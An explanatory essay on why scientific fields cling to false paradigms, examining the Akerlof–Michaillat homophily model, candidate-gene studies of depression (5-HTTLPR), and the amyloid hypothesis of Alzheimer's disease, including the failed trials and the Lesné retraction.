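In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists in Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour. One species always died out, but it was sometimes the fitter one, which they had not expected. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species gained a lead tended to extend it. An earlier version of the model, Akerlof and Michaillat's *Beetles* (2017), is named after these experiments.

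In the 2018 version a field has two paradigms, one better than the other, and nobody knows which is which. A share σ of the established scientists hold the better one. Every established scientist trains students at rate λ, and students keep their supervisor's paradigm for life. When a student comes up for tenure, an established scientist chosen at random decides the case. Successful candidates train students of their own and retire at rate δ, and the others leave. Three more quantities describe the decision:

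- Significance, α, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the better paradigm.
- Power, 1−β, is the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm, so β is the probability of promoting one.
- Bias, ε, is the proportion by which evaluators adjust α and β to favour their own side.

The adjustment represents homophily. Research under the better paradigm is better on average, so power exceeds significance. But luck and skill also matter, and evaluators make mistakes in both directions. Power here describes the field's whole system of judging work. It can be low because no good test exists, or because those who decide on promotions ignore the tests. Akerlof and Michaillat put surgery in the second group, since trainees in breast surgery qualified by showing that they could perform a radical mastectomy.

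An evaluator from the better paradigm rejects a candidate from the same side with probability (1−ε)α, and an evaluator from the worse paradigm does so with probability (1+ε)α. The better side supplies the evaluator with probability σ, so the average chance of rejection is

α̂ = σ(1−ε)α + (1−σ)(1+ε)α = (1+ε)α − 2εασ

By the same steps, a candidate from the worse paradigm wins promotion with probability β̂ = (1+ε)β − 2εβσ. The better side's advantage, J, is the difference between the two promotion rates:

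J(σ) = (1 − α̂) − β̂ = 1 − (1+ε)(α+β) + 2ε(α+β)σ

The number of established scientists grows at rate λ(1−α̂) − δ on the better side and λβ̂ − δ on the worse side. If B and W are the numbers on each side, then σ = B/(B+W), and differentiating this shows that σ changes at σ(1−σ) times the gap between the two growth rates. The retirement rate cancels, which leaves

σ̇ = λσ(1−σ)J(σ)

Only J can be negative, so its sign decides which side gains. The training rate λ changes the speed and nothing else. Setting J to zero gives the threshold:

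σ* = ½[1 − (1−α−β)/((α+β)ε)]

Above σ*, the better paradigm spreads until everyone holds it, and below σ* it disappears. If the formula gives a negative number, there is no trap, and everyone eventually adopts the better paradigm whatever the starting point.

Without bias, J is power minus significance, which is always positive. The better paradigm then always wins, though slowly if power is low. The economist Milton Friedman made much the same claim in 1953, arguing that a shortage of experiments slows the weeding out of bad theories but doesn't prevent it. In the model, Friedman is wrong because of homophily.

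### A worked example

Let α = 0.5, power = 0.55 and ε = 0.1. Then β = 0.45, α+β = 0.95, and

σ* = ½[1 − 0.05/(0.95 × 0.1)] ≈ 0.24

A better paradigm that starts with 20% of the field is below the threshold, σ*. Its candidates succeed 47.0% of the time and their rivals 47.7%, so its share shrinks. It then has fewer evaluators, which puts its candidates at a greater disadvantage. Raising power to 0.6 lowers σ* to about −0.06, and halving the bias to 0.05 lowers it to about −0.03. Either change makes the threshold negative, so the better paradigm can grow however small its initial share.

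In this example, if tenured careers last thirty years and the field stays about the same size, λ is roughly 0.07 a year, and the better paradigm takes about 750 years to fall from 20% of the field to 10%. Raising power to 0.6 makes it grow instead, but at the same λ it still takes nearly 300 years to go from 20% to half. Akerlof and Michaillat stress the difference between slow progress and no progress, but with tests this weak, no one in the field would live long enough to see it.

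A trap exists whenever the bias ε is greater than d/(1−d), where d is power minus significance. In the example d is 0.05, so a bias just above 5% is enough. *Beetles* quotes an estimate that statistical tests in the social and behavioural sciences have had an average power of 0.24 at a significance of 0.05. If promotion decisions had the same power and significance, d would be 0.19 and the trap would need a bias above 23%. A very slight bias can therefore halt progress only when evaluators can barely tell good work from bad, although Michaillat's summary for general readers, *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, warns that even the slightest bias may do so.

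There is good evidence that people favour their own side, even when psychologists divide boys into groups by whether they prefer Klee or Kandinsky. Akerlof and Michaillat also cite studies of peer review and academic hiring, but they do not estimate ε for any field, and it is hard to see how anyone would. In one study they discuss, of about a thousand submissions to three leading medical journals, the 14 papers that were later cited most had all been rejected at least once. These rejections may reflect bias against new ideas or only editors' mistakes, and telling which would require a separate measure of quality.

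### Where the assumptions fail

The model's assumption that nobody changes their mind fits breast surgery badly. If surgeons practise for thirty years and every newcomer after 1971 rejected the radical operation, retirements would have cut its support among New Jersey surgeons from 83% to about 66% by 1977. The poll that year found 37%, so many working surgeons must have changed their practice. Because the model leaves out such changes, it cannot explain how the operation ended, though it may help to explain why it lasted.

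*Beetles* includes a variant in which some students defect to the other paradigm and bias is a fixed number of percentage points. With a bias of five points, which is close to the example above, the trap disappears if supervisors train more than about six defectors for every hundred loyal students. The better paradigm then ends up with a majority, and a minority keeps to the worse one. Students in this variant defect in both directions regardless of evidence, so a field whose members respond to evidence even a little should escape more easily.

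Akerlof and Michaillat's own example of bloodletting raises a similar difficulty. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients whom doctors bled early died 76% more often than those bled later. Doctors largely ignored the result, and an influential textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. But *Beetles* adds, as the 2018 article does not, that bloodletting declined greatly during the nineteenth century anyway, because doctors had adopted new theories of what causes disease. In the 2018 model, however, only an increase in power can rescue a trapped field.

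The model includes only two paradigms, which probably makes fields look more stubborn than they are. Surgeons in the 1970s could choose among at least four operations, and most switched to the next less extensive one, the modified radical mastectomy. They stopped removing the chest muscles but still removed the lymph nodes, as Halsted had taught.

The assumption that evaluators are chosen at random matters more. Akerlof and Michaillat report that Friedman's claim still fails when a committee replaces the single evaluator, but established circles may hold more than their share of panel seats, as some stars' former collaborators seem to have done. If the better side's share of evaluators is only half its share of the field, the threshold in the example doubles to about 47%. If each side instead judges only its own students, 55% of the better side's students succeed, compared with 49.5% of the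 other side's, and the better paradigm grows however small it starts. A minority with its own journals and departments may therefore be much safer than one that has to persuade the majority's referees.

The model also assumes that both sides train students equally fast. *Beetles* extends the model to drop this assumption, which gives whichever side trains students faster an advantage unrelated to truth. With the example's values for power and significance, and no bias, the worse paradigm wins if its supervisors train just over 11% more students. A paradigm that generates plenty of easy thesis topics could therefore last a long time.

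### Other models of scientific communities

Other models produce false consensus without homophily. Brock and Durlauf's 1999 model does so by assuming that scientists want to agree with one another. A later model by Nissen and colleagues shows how a false claim can become accepted as fact when journals prefer positive results.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who have no biases or career interests and choose repeatedly between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses whichever treatment looks better so far, and updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the better treatment does badly by chance early on, everyone may drop it, and no new results arrive to correct the mistake. Communities in which everyone sees everyone else's results agree faster but settle on the worse treatment more often, because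 one unlucky result misleads everyone at once. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that communities with less communication are more accurate only when the problem is hard, with small differences between the treatments and little data.

This changes Akerlof and Michaillat's conclusion considerably. In their model, unbiased evaluators always reach the truth eventually because evidence about both paradigms keeps arriving, however few people work on one of them, whereas in Zollman's model, evidence about an option arrives only while somebody is still using it. Breast surgery before the 1970s was closer to Zollman's model, because nearly every American surgeon performed the radical operation and doctors could observe few women who had been treated without it.

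## Candidate genes for depression

Researchers looking for the genes behind depression had many comparisons to learn from, unlike breast surgeons, who for decades had too few. In *The Genetics of Major Depression*, Flint and Kendler (2014) found more than 1,500 articles on genetic association and depression, covering almost 200 genes, and few research groups agreed with one another. Nearly all the tests were too weak to be conclusive.

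### The method and its most famous gene

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s researchers could not afford to search the whole genome for the variants responsible, so they picked a gene whose known biology suggested a link with depression and checked whether one version was more common among depressed people. These candidate-gene studies typically involved a few hundred people.

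Genes that affect serotonin were obvious candidates because common antidepressants block the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. The gene for this transporter has a variant called 5-HTTLPR in its control region. The variant comes in a short and a long version, and the short version makes the gene less active. In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues linked 5-HTTLPR to anxiety-related personality traits. Later studies of depression itself gave inconsistent results.

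In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues proposed an explanation. They studied 847 young adults from a group that researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had followed since early childhood. The variant was not directly associated with depression, but stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26 were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried a short copy. Among those who had been through four or more such events, 33% of carriers were depressed at 26, compared with 17% of people with two long copies. The latter group had only 29 people, so 17% is about five of them.

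Caspi's team tested the interaction on four measures of depression and got p-values from 0.01 to 0.056. They also checked that the stressful events did not "predict" depression that came before them, and called clinical speculation premature until others had replicated the finding.

Other researchers were less patient, and the paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) describes how research on the variant extended to antidepressants. A meta-analysis of 15 studies concluded that the variant affected how well the drugs worked, and a cost-effectiveness analysis recommended testing patients for it.

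### Why a few hundred people were not enough

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) compares the sample sizes of the old studies with those needed to detect the effects that later, much larger studies found. In a 2018 study of about 480,000 people, each copy of the variant with the strongest signal for depression multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044. A study needs about 34,100 people to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold. The median sample in 103 studies of gene–environment interaction from 2000 to 2009 was 345 people.

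The chance that a study of 345 people would detect such an effect is easy to estimate. Suppose half of them are depressed and the two versions of the gene are equally common. The standard error of the log odds ratio is then about √(8/N), where N is the number of people, and the true effect is ln(1.044) = 0.043. So

standard error = √(8/345) ≈ 0.152

effect ÷ standard error ≈ 0.28

power = P(Z > 1.96 − 0.28) + P(Z < −1.96 − 0.28) ≈ 0.047 + 0.012 ≈ 0.059

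where Z is a standard normal variable. The study would report a significant result 5.9% of the time if the gene mattered and 5% of the time if it did not, which is about as close to zero information as a test can get. A significant estimate would also need an odds ratio of at least 1.35 (or below 0.74), grossly overstating the effect, and about one in five would point in the wrong direction.

Interactions between a gene and stress are even harder to detect than the gene's main effect. If half the sample has experienced the stress, the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people.

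Yet 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. One reason is that researchers could run many tests. A study with five measures of depression and four of stress allows twenty, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Selective publication is probably the other reason. In the same set of studies, 96% of novel findings were significant but only 27% of replication attempts were, and the negative replications had larger samples than the positive ones.

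Replication Index's *The 5-HTTLPR Debacle* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from 1,262 test results in 181 articles on the variant. It fitted a statistical model to the significant results and estimated that 19% of tests should have reached significance, whereas 63% of the published ones had. The sample included tests unrelated to the gene, which probably made the literature look better than it was.

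### Seven attempts to add up the evidence

Researchers usually compensate for small studies by pooling them in a meta-analysis. Teams led by Munafò, Risch, Karg, Sharpley and Bleys did this for 5-HTTLPR and stress, and Robert Culverhouse led a larger collaboration that reanalysed the raw data. The table's figures come from *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*, *The serotonin theory of depression* and the most recent meta-analysis, *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*. An odds ratio of 1 means no interaction.

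| Lead author or title, year | Data | Interaction found? | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò, 2009 | 5 studies | No | |
| Risch, 2009 | 14 studies | No | |
| Karg, 2011 | 54 studies, 40,749 people | Yes | |
| Sharpley, 2014 | 81 studies, 55,269 people | Yes | |
| Bleys, 2018 | 51 studies, 51,449 people | Yes | 1.18 (1.09–1.28) |
| Culverhouse, 2018 | 31 data sets, 38,802 people | No | 1.05 (0.91–1.21) |
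| *Time moderates the interplay*, 2022 | 22 studies, 27,383 people | Yes | 1.14 (1.03–1.27) |

Taylor and Munafò (2016), in *Triangulating meta-analyses*, use this literature to show how much a meta-analysis's result can depend on the analyst's choices. Sharpley's team, for example, combined p-values instead of effect sizes. A more basic weakness of pooling published results is that adding more studies makes the wrong answer look more certain if researchers mostly publish their positive findings.

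Culverhouse's collaboration was designed to avoid this. Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) published their plan in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* before the analysis began. They invited groups with unpublished data to join, and every group ran the same program on its own records. They found no significant interaction for any definition of stress or depression, or in any subgroup. The odds ratio of 1.05 is based on 21,135 of the participants, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include a small effect. The team concluded that any interaction must be modest and limited to particular situations.

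Border's team then tested 18 popular candidate genes on data from 621,214 people. For 5-HTTLPR, they used the UK Biobank, a large British health study in which about 115,000 people had answered detailed questions about depression. The Biobank had not measured the variant, so the team inferred it from neighbouring DNA, with an estimated accuracy of at least 92%. They registered their main analyses in advance and used a significance threshold far more lenient than geneticists normally allow.

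They found no effect of 5-HTTLPR, alone or in combination with stress. The lowest p-value in its 32 interaction tests was 0.041. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce a p-value at least that low about three times in four. Only one of the 16 individual variants they tested, in a gene called COMT, passed the threshold, and its effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take more than 100,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

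Depression can still have a genetic basis. In the University of Colorado's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, said that very many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect.

### The case for gene–environment interaction

Defenders of the original finding have mostly argued that large studies measure the wrong things or measure them badly. The Dunedin researchers interviewed people they had known since childhood, whereas the UK Biobank sent out online questionnaires. In *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, Moffitt and Caspi (2014) asked Culverhouse's team to drop one of its two main analyses and to include studies with fewer than 300 participants.

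Bad measurement can hide a real effect, so Border's team simulated it. They assumed an effect just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to detect half the time, then replaced half of all diagnoses and half of all records of trauma with coin tosses. With a sample as large as theirs, they would still have detected the effect almost every time. Their measures also picked up known effects, such as that of childhood trauma, which multiplied the odds of depression by 1.655. The odds ratio for its interaction with 5-HTTLPR was 0.988. They might have missed a much smaller interaction, but the early studies could not have detected one that small either.

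A different defence is that the interaction exists only under certain conditions. Caspi's team had allowed for this from the start, writing in 2003, "If risk exposure differs between samples, candidate genes may fail replication" (quoted by Heimer in *Cooking with Nature And Nurture*). By 2015, *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* listed further possibilities, including that the effect might appear only at certain ages, in one sex, after certain kinds of stress or in some subtypes of depression. The 2022 meta-analysis found an interaction with chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43) but none with acute stress (1.01).

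Any of these refinements could be true, but they all change what Lakatos called the protective belt. The chronic-stress version fits some existing studies, but there is little support for it in the two large tests, which both examined childhood abuse and found no interaction. Its supporters should specify the stress, the outcome and the size of the effect before testing the prediction on tens of thousands of new people.

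The broader idea that genes affect how people respond to stress has better support. When Caspi's team published, behavioural geneticists already had evidence that stressful events raise the risk of depression more in people at high overall genetic risk. Border's study ruled out a few popular variants as the explanation. It did not test whether a person's total inherited risk, spread over thousands of variants, changes the effect of stress.

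### How far researchers have moved on

Border's team found that interest in depression candidate genes had not declined by 2016. Replication Index, which counted 650 articles with "5-HTTLPR" in the title, found that both publications and citations were falling by 2022. Only 262 of its 1,262 test results came from articles published after 2015. According to *Research hotspots and trends*, annual papers on the genetics of depression rose from 441 in 2012 to 809 in 2021, so researchers had not lost interest in the wider subject.

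The clearest institutional change came from the US National Institute of Mental Health, a major funder. According to the review *Major Depressive Disorder*, its advisory workgroup on genomics recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits in favour of large, unbiased searches. The recommendation did not ban candidate-gene studies, and it came before Border's paper, which cites it in support.

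Some researchers still use the candidate gene method. *Ditching candidate gene association studies*, a 2021 editorial, found 269 publications on COMT from 2020, many of which tested the gene for association with complex traits such as pain or cognitive performance. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, also from 2021, reported no association in patients from north-western Pakistan but recommended studying the six genes in more detail. *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms* (2023) tested 5-HTTLPR in people receiving treatment for hepatitis C. *Sports genomics research in Turkish athlete populations 2019 to 2026* found that 64 of 70 genetic reports used candidate genes.

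Some of the remaining work has a better rationale. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* (2026) argues for targeted studies of how psychiatric patients respond to drugs. It distinguishes current targeted work from the early studies, which it accepts were exploratory and lacked robust prior evidence.

### What kept the idea going, and what replaced it

The length of the delay again depends on which evidence is treated as decisive. After Laramie Duncan and Keller published their review of the 103 interaction studies in 2011, a competent reader had good reason to distrust the existing evidence, though not yet to conclude that the hypothesis was false. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis came in 2018 and 2019, when the decline had probably already begun. Researchers therefore spent five to ten years on a literature that they had reason to think unreliable, and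 gave up the idea fairly quickly once someone had tested it properly.

I don't think weak tests alone are to blame, because researchers could have calculated the statistical power of a study of 345 people at any time.

Researchers in the 1990s did not know how small the true effects would be. Weak tests also protected the idea, because a small study that found nothing proved very little, and defenders could correctly say so. When large samples became available, defenders had another answer because the hypothesis was flexible.

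The evidence about the influence of careers is circumstantial. Candidate-gene studies were cheap, quick and likely to yield something publishable, which must have appealed to researchers who needed publications. Moffitt and Caspi defended their own finding, as most scientists would. Duncan changed position, having written a candidate-gene study of depression in 2009 and co-written the critical review two years later. In *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete*, Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon (2019) say that newer results should entirely supersede the 2009 paper.

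A genome-wide association study tests millions of common variants at once, without guessing which genes matter. To limit false positives, it requires a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 0.05 divided by a million tests. Meeting this threshold takes very large samples, which became practical as genotyping costs fell (chips now cost under $100 each, according to The Mental Elf) and research groups pooled their data.

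Duncan and colleagues point to the strongest common variant for schizophrenia, whose p-value fell from 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in a sample of about 7,000 people in 2009 to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² in 52,000 people in 2011 and 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ in 150,000 people in 2014. Evidence for a real effect should strengthen like this as samples grow, but candidate-gene results became less clear as studies accumulated. The 2018 study found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression, none of which implicated a traditional candidate gene.

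Kuhn's claim that scientists drop a paradigm only when they have another fits this case better than it fits vitamin E, but the timing complicates it. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, noted that genome-wide studies had quickly taken over from candidate-gene studies, although they had not yet clearly identified any variants for depression. Geneticists presumably switched because the new method was already working for other disorders. Meanwhile, candidate-gene papers on depression kept appearing at the old rate.

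The most likely reason is that the new method did not replace the old one for everybody. A psychiatrist with 300 patients could not run a genome-wide study without joining a consortium. Genome-wide studies offered a psychologist interested in childhood stress a list of variants with tiny effects, mostly in poorly understood stretches of DNA, in place of a single gene with an understandable link to serotonin. The large data sets mattered to these researchers mainly because Border's team could use them to test the old hypothesis directly.

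## The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease

Studies with very large samples mostly settled the argument over 5-HTTLPR. Drug companies have tested the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease on more than 20,000 patients, but researchers still disagree about whether it is wrong.

### The hypothesis and its genetic support

The brains of people who die with Alzheimer's contain two kinds of abnormal deposit. Plaques form between nerve cells and consist mainly of a protein fragment called amyloid beta. Tangles form inside the cells and consist of another protein, tau. In *Alzheimer's disease* (1992), a two-page article in *Science*, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid deposition comes first and leads to tangles, cell death and dementia. *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline* quotes their description of amyloid deposition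 as "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology".

If so, a drug that stops the brain from making amyloid, or clears it away, should prevent or slow the disease. *The rare and the common*, a history of Alzheimer's drug development, quotes Hardy's later remark that the 1992 paper was something "even a venture capitalist or a corporate CEO can read to the end".

The genetic evidence for the hypothesis is strong. Selkoe and Hardy (2016), in *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years*, set out the defenders' case. Cells make amyloid beta by cutting up a larger protein called APP. Every dominant mutation known to cause early-onset Alzheimer's alters either APP or presenilin, the part of an enzyme that makes one of the cuts. The APP gene is on chromosome 21, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of that chromosome, always develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's.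 A few people without Down's syndrome have an extra copy of APP alone, and they get Alzheimer's, typically in their mid-fifties. The disease does not develop in the few people who have Down's syndrome without the extra APP gene. A rare APP mutation lowers amyloid production throughout life, and its carriers have a lower risk of Alzheimer's.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary Alzheimer's in old age. The inherited early-onset forms make up less than 5% of cases, according to *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* (Behl, 2024). Behl, a critic who once worked on amyloid, traces the field's narrowing to a 1976 editorial that urged doctors to treat the rare dementia of middle age and the common dementia of old age as one disease. Between 30% and 40% of mentally healthy old people have amyloid deposits, and tangles match the severity of dementia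 better than plaques do.

Selkoe and Hardy reply that amyloid acts early and that later changes, including tangles, cause most of the damage, so the amount of plaque need not match the symptoms. They also point out that APOE4, a common gene variant that raises the risk of ordinary Alzheimer's, impairs the brain's ability to clear amyloid. Other critics accept that the mutations cause disease but doubt that they do so through amyloid, because the mutations also change several other products of APP. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* noted in 2014 that, if these critics are right, anti-amyloid drugs would fail even in some or all of the early-onset cases.

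### The failed trials

The table lists the best-known failures. Its details come from *Unraveling the Gordian knot*, *Navigating the treatment landscape of Alzheimer's disease*, *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* and *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules*.

| Drug | Type | Outcome of the late-stage trials |
|---|---|---|
| Semagacestat | Blocks an enzyme that makes amyloid | Patients got worse |
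| Bapineuzumab | Antibody against amyloid | No benefit in mild to moderate disease (2012) |
| Solanezumab | Antibody | No benefit in mild disease |
| Verubecestat | Blocks another such enzyme | Less amyloid, but no slowing of decline (2017) |
| Crenezumab | Antibody | No benefit in early disease (2019) |
| Aducanumab | Antibody | Less plaque; one trial positive, one negative |
| Gantenerumab | Antibody | Much less plaque in many patients, but no significant benefit (2022) |

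Defenders of the hypothesis had an explanation for each round of failed trials. By 2016 Selkoe and Hardy could argue that some of the drugs barely reached the brain, that most trials had enrolled patients too late, and that up to a quarter of the participants in older trials had no amyloid at all, so they did not have Alzheimer's. The last point is more than an excuse, because enrolling people without the disease was a serious flaw in those trials.

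Their other argument has held up less well. They gave most weight to post hoc analyses, which researchers choose after seeing the data. These suggested that solanezumab, crenezumab and aducanumab had slowed decline in patients with the mildest disease. Solanezumab and crenezumab then failed in trials of such patients, and aducanumab's two trials had conflicting results.

### Lecanemab and donanemab

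Two more antibodies did better. The main measure in most of these trials is the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning. *Advancing Care in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those who took lecanemab, one of the two, for 18 months declined 27% less on this scale than those on placebo (95% interval 14% to 39%). If patients decline at a steady rate, someone on the drug would be as ill after 18 months as someone on placebo after about 13.

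The donanemab trial randomised 1,736 people, according to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026). Among the 1,182 with low or medium levels of tau, the drug slowed decline on the CDR-SB by 36%, and it removed 84% of plaque on average. *Advancements in Pharmacological Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that scans showed brain swelling in 24% of those who took it, a quarter of whom had symptoms, and bleeding in 31.4%. Three people died. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* reports swelling in 40.6% of people with two copies of APOE4 and 15.7% of those with none.

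The US Food and Drug Administration gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 and approved donanemab a year later. European regulators rejected donanemab but later reversed their decision, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Alzheimer's disease*. Their approval excludes people with two copies of APOE4. Britain's National Health Service decided not to pay for either drug.

### Does the benefit matter to patients?

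In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of these anti-amyloid antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. It concluded that the drugs' effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia was "trivial", and that future research should focus on other mechanisms. Brain swelling affected 119 in 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 in 1,000 on placebo.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) pointed out that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, so the average is a poor guide to the two that worked. The World Dementia Council added that older trials had included people without confirmed amyloid.

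This is a good objection to Cochrane's advice about future research, but a weaker defence of the drugs now on sale. *Anti-Amyloid Antibodies in the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, a September 2026 summary of 11 reviews, covered only lecanemab and donanemab. It found an average difference of 0.485 points out of 18 on the CDR-SB, and most of the effects were below or close to the smallest that doctors regard as meaningful. These results may slightly overstate the benefit, because patients whose brains swell can often guess that they are on the real drug.

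Supporters answer that a small difference could grow with time. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reported increasing benefits over three years. But everyone in the original trial could take donanemab after the first 76 weeks, so the comparison group came from a separate study. Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *Long-term extension data do not robustly support clinical disease course modification*, argued that the report offered very few direct comparisons between people who started the drug early and those who started late. Such comparisons would have kept the benefit of randomisation.

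Another argument is that trials succeed when the drug clears plaque from enough patients. In *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies*, Pang, Brothers and colleagues (2026) found that people whose plaque cleared on aducanumab declined less than those whose plaque did not. Most of the team worked for Biogen, which developed the drug. But researchers can't randomly assign patients to clear their plaque, so those who did may have had milder disease to begin with.

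Even a successful drug aimed at tau would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, which has always placed tau further down the same chain of events. In November 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reported interim results for one such drug, diranersen. At the most promising dose, patients declined 38% less over 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. If larger trials confirm this, tau will look like the better target for people who already have symptoms.

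### Did believers shut out their rivals?

In 2019 the science writer Sharon Begley published *How an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure* in the health publication STAT. She interviewed more than two dozen scientists with other theories, who said believers in amyloid had held back their work for decades. Several who tried to start companies said investors and large drug firms would back only an amyloid approach. Begley accepted that the believers sincerely thought amyloid was the quickest route to a drug, and she did not allege a conspiracy.

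Others have made similar charges. Guth (2026), in *Free Neuropathology*, partly blames entrenched interests among members of grant and editorial panels. Behl complains that the wider field took more than ten years to notice evidence, published in the 1990s, for a rival theory in which nerve cells fail to dispose of damaged proteins.

The funding figures are suggestive at best. The NIH was spending $1.6 billion a year on amyloid projects by 2022, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN, but that sum does not show what share went to other ideas. More than half of the drugs in the final phase of testing in 2018 targeted amyloid, but *Pharmacotherapy of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the number of anti-amyloid drugs in earlier phases fell by 40% between 2017 and 2018. Companies were evidently responding to the failures, and the late-stage trials resulted from decisions made years before.

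Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis say that it won acceptance because of the evidence. Selkoe and Hardy say it met "considerable skepticism" for years and gained ground as data accumulated. Karen Ashe, an Alzheimer's researcher at the University of Minnesota, says that decades of human genetics and mouse experiments led drug developers to amyloid.

The testimony is probably right that work on other theories was harder to fund. Two dozen scientists described the same experience. They are the people most likely to feel wronged, but their agreement is still real evidence, and it fits the finding that eminent scientists' surviving collaborators may influence grants. The charge about publication is weaker, because critics published prominent attacks on the hypothesis in 1998, 2002 and 2004. Amyloid's dominance is also unlikely to explain the lack of a cure. Guth's own count of 567 trials found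 failures across every type of drug, including those aimed at tau, inflammation and metabolism.

### The Lesné affair

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found a cluster of amyloid molecules, Aβ*56, in mice with failing memories. When they injected it into healthy young rodents, it impaired their memory. The finding seemed to explain why plaques match symptoms so poorly, since the harmful form of amyloid might be one that is not bound up in plaques.

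Sixteen years later Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, found suspicious images in 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of them about Aβ*56. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* describes, for example, bands that were supposed to show two different proteins but were exact copies of each other. Schrag alerted the NIH and the journals in January 2022, and the journalist Charles Piller made the case public in *Science* that July, after independent image analysts agreed there were problems.

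*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2024. The *Retraction Note* (2024) cites "splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool". Ashe and five other authors agreed with the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one author did not reply.

Some accounts treat the paper as a foundation of the field. About 2,300 studies had cited it by 2022, and GEN credits it with doing much to popularise the amyloid hypothesis. *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an extract from Piller's book *Doctored*, goes further and blames years of misconduct for the lack of progress.

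Most of the Alzheimer's researchers whom Alzforum consulted thought that little had depended on the Aβ*56 paper, and the dates support them. The hypothesis was 14 years old when the paper appeared, and the genetic evidence does not depend on it. Ashe says that no clinical trial has targeted the type of amyloid that includes Aβ*56. Lecanemab came from a different line of work. *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?* (Yassine, 2026) traces that work to a mutation that Lars Lannfelt and colleagues described in a Swedish family in 2001. These researchers have reputations to protect, but this part of their defence is easy to check.

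The affair is more troubling as an example of how slowly a field corrects its literature. Many researchers told Alzforum that they had tried and failed to replicate the finding, and most never published their attempts. Dennis Selkoe was an exception, reporting in 2008 that his laboratory could not find Aβ*56 in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. Specialists could learn of the other failures from colleagues, but the published literature contained very few warnings, even though the finding had been cited thousands of times.

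### Telling patience from stubbornness

The decisive evidence on the amyloid hypothesis may not have arrived yet, so nobody can say how much of the past thirty years of work on it was due to inertia. Such evidence has arrived in breast surgery and depression genetics, although people can argue about when.

Much of the delay comes from the disease itself. Twenty years passed between the 1992 paper and the failure of bapineuzumab. Testing each new version of the hypothesis requires another trial in which patients take a drug for 18 months or more. Researchers who believe treatment must start before symptoms appear have to wait even longer. *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, a trial with a planned enrolment of 2,996 people, began in August 2021 and should produce its main results in November 2027.

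Defenders revised the hypothesis after each failure, as Lakatos would expect in both good and bad research programmes. The revised version made the risky prediction that antibodies would work if doctors gave them early to people with confirmed amyloid and the drugs cleared enough plaque. The results for lecanemab and donanemab matched this prediction, though the effect was small and gantenerumab is an awkward exception. Hardy acknowledged in 2022 that researchers once had the idea of "a magic bullet" and no longer do.

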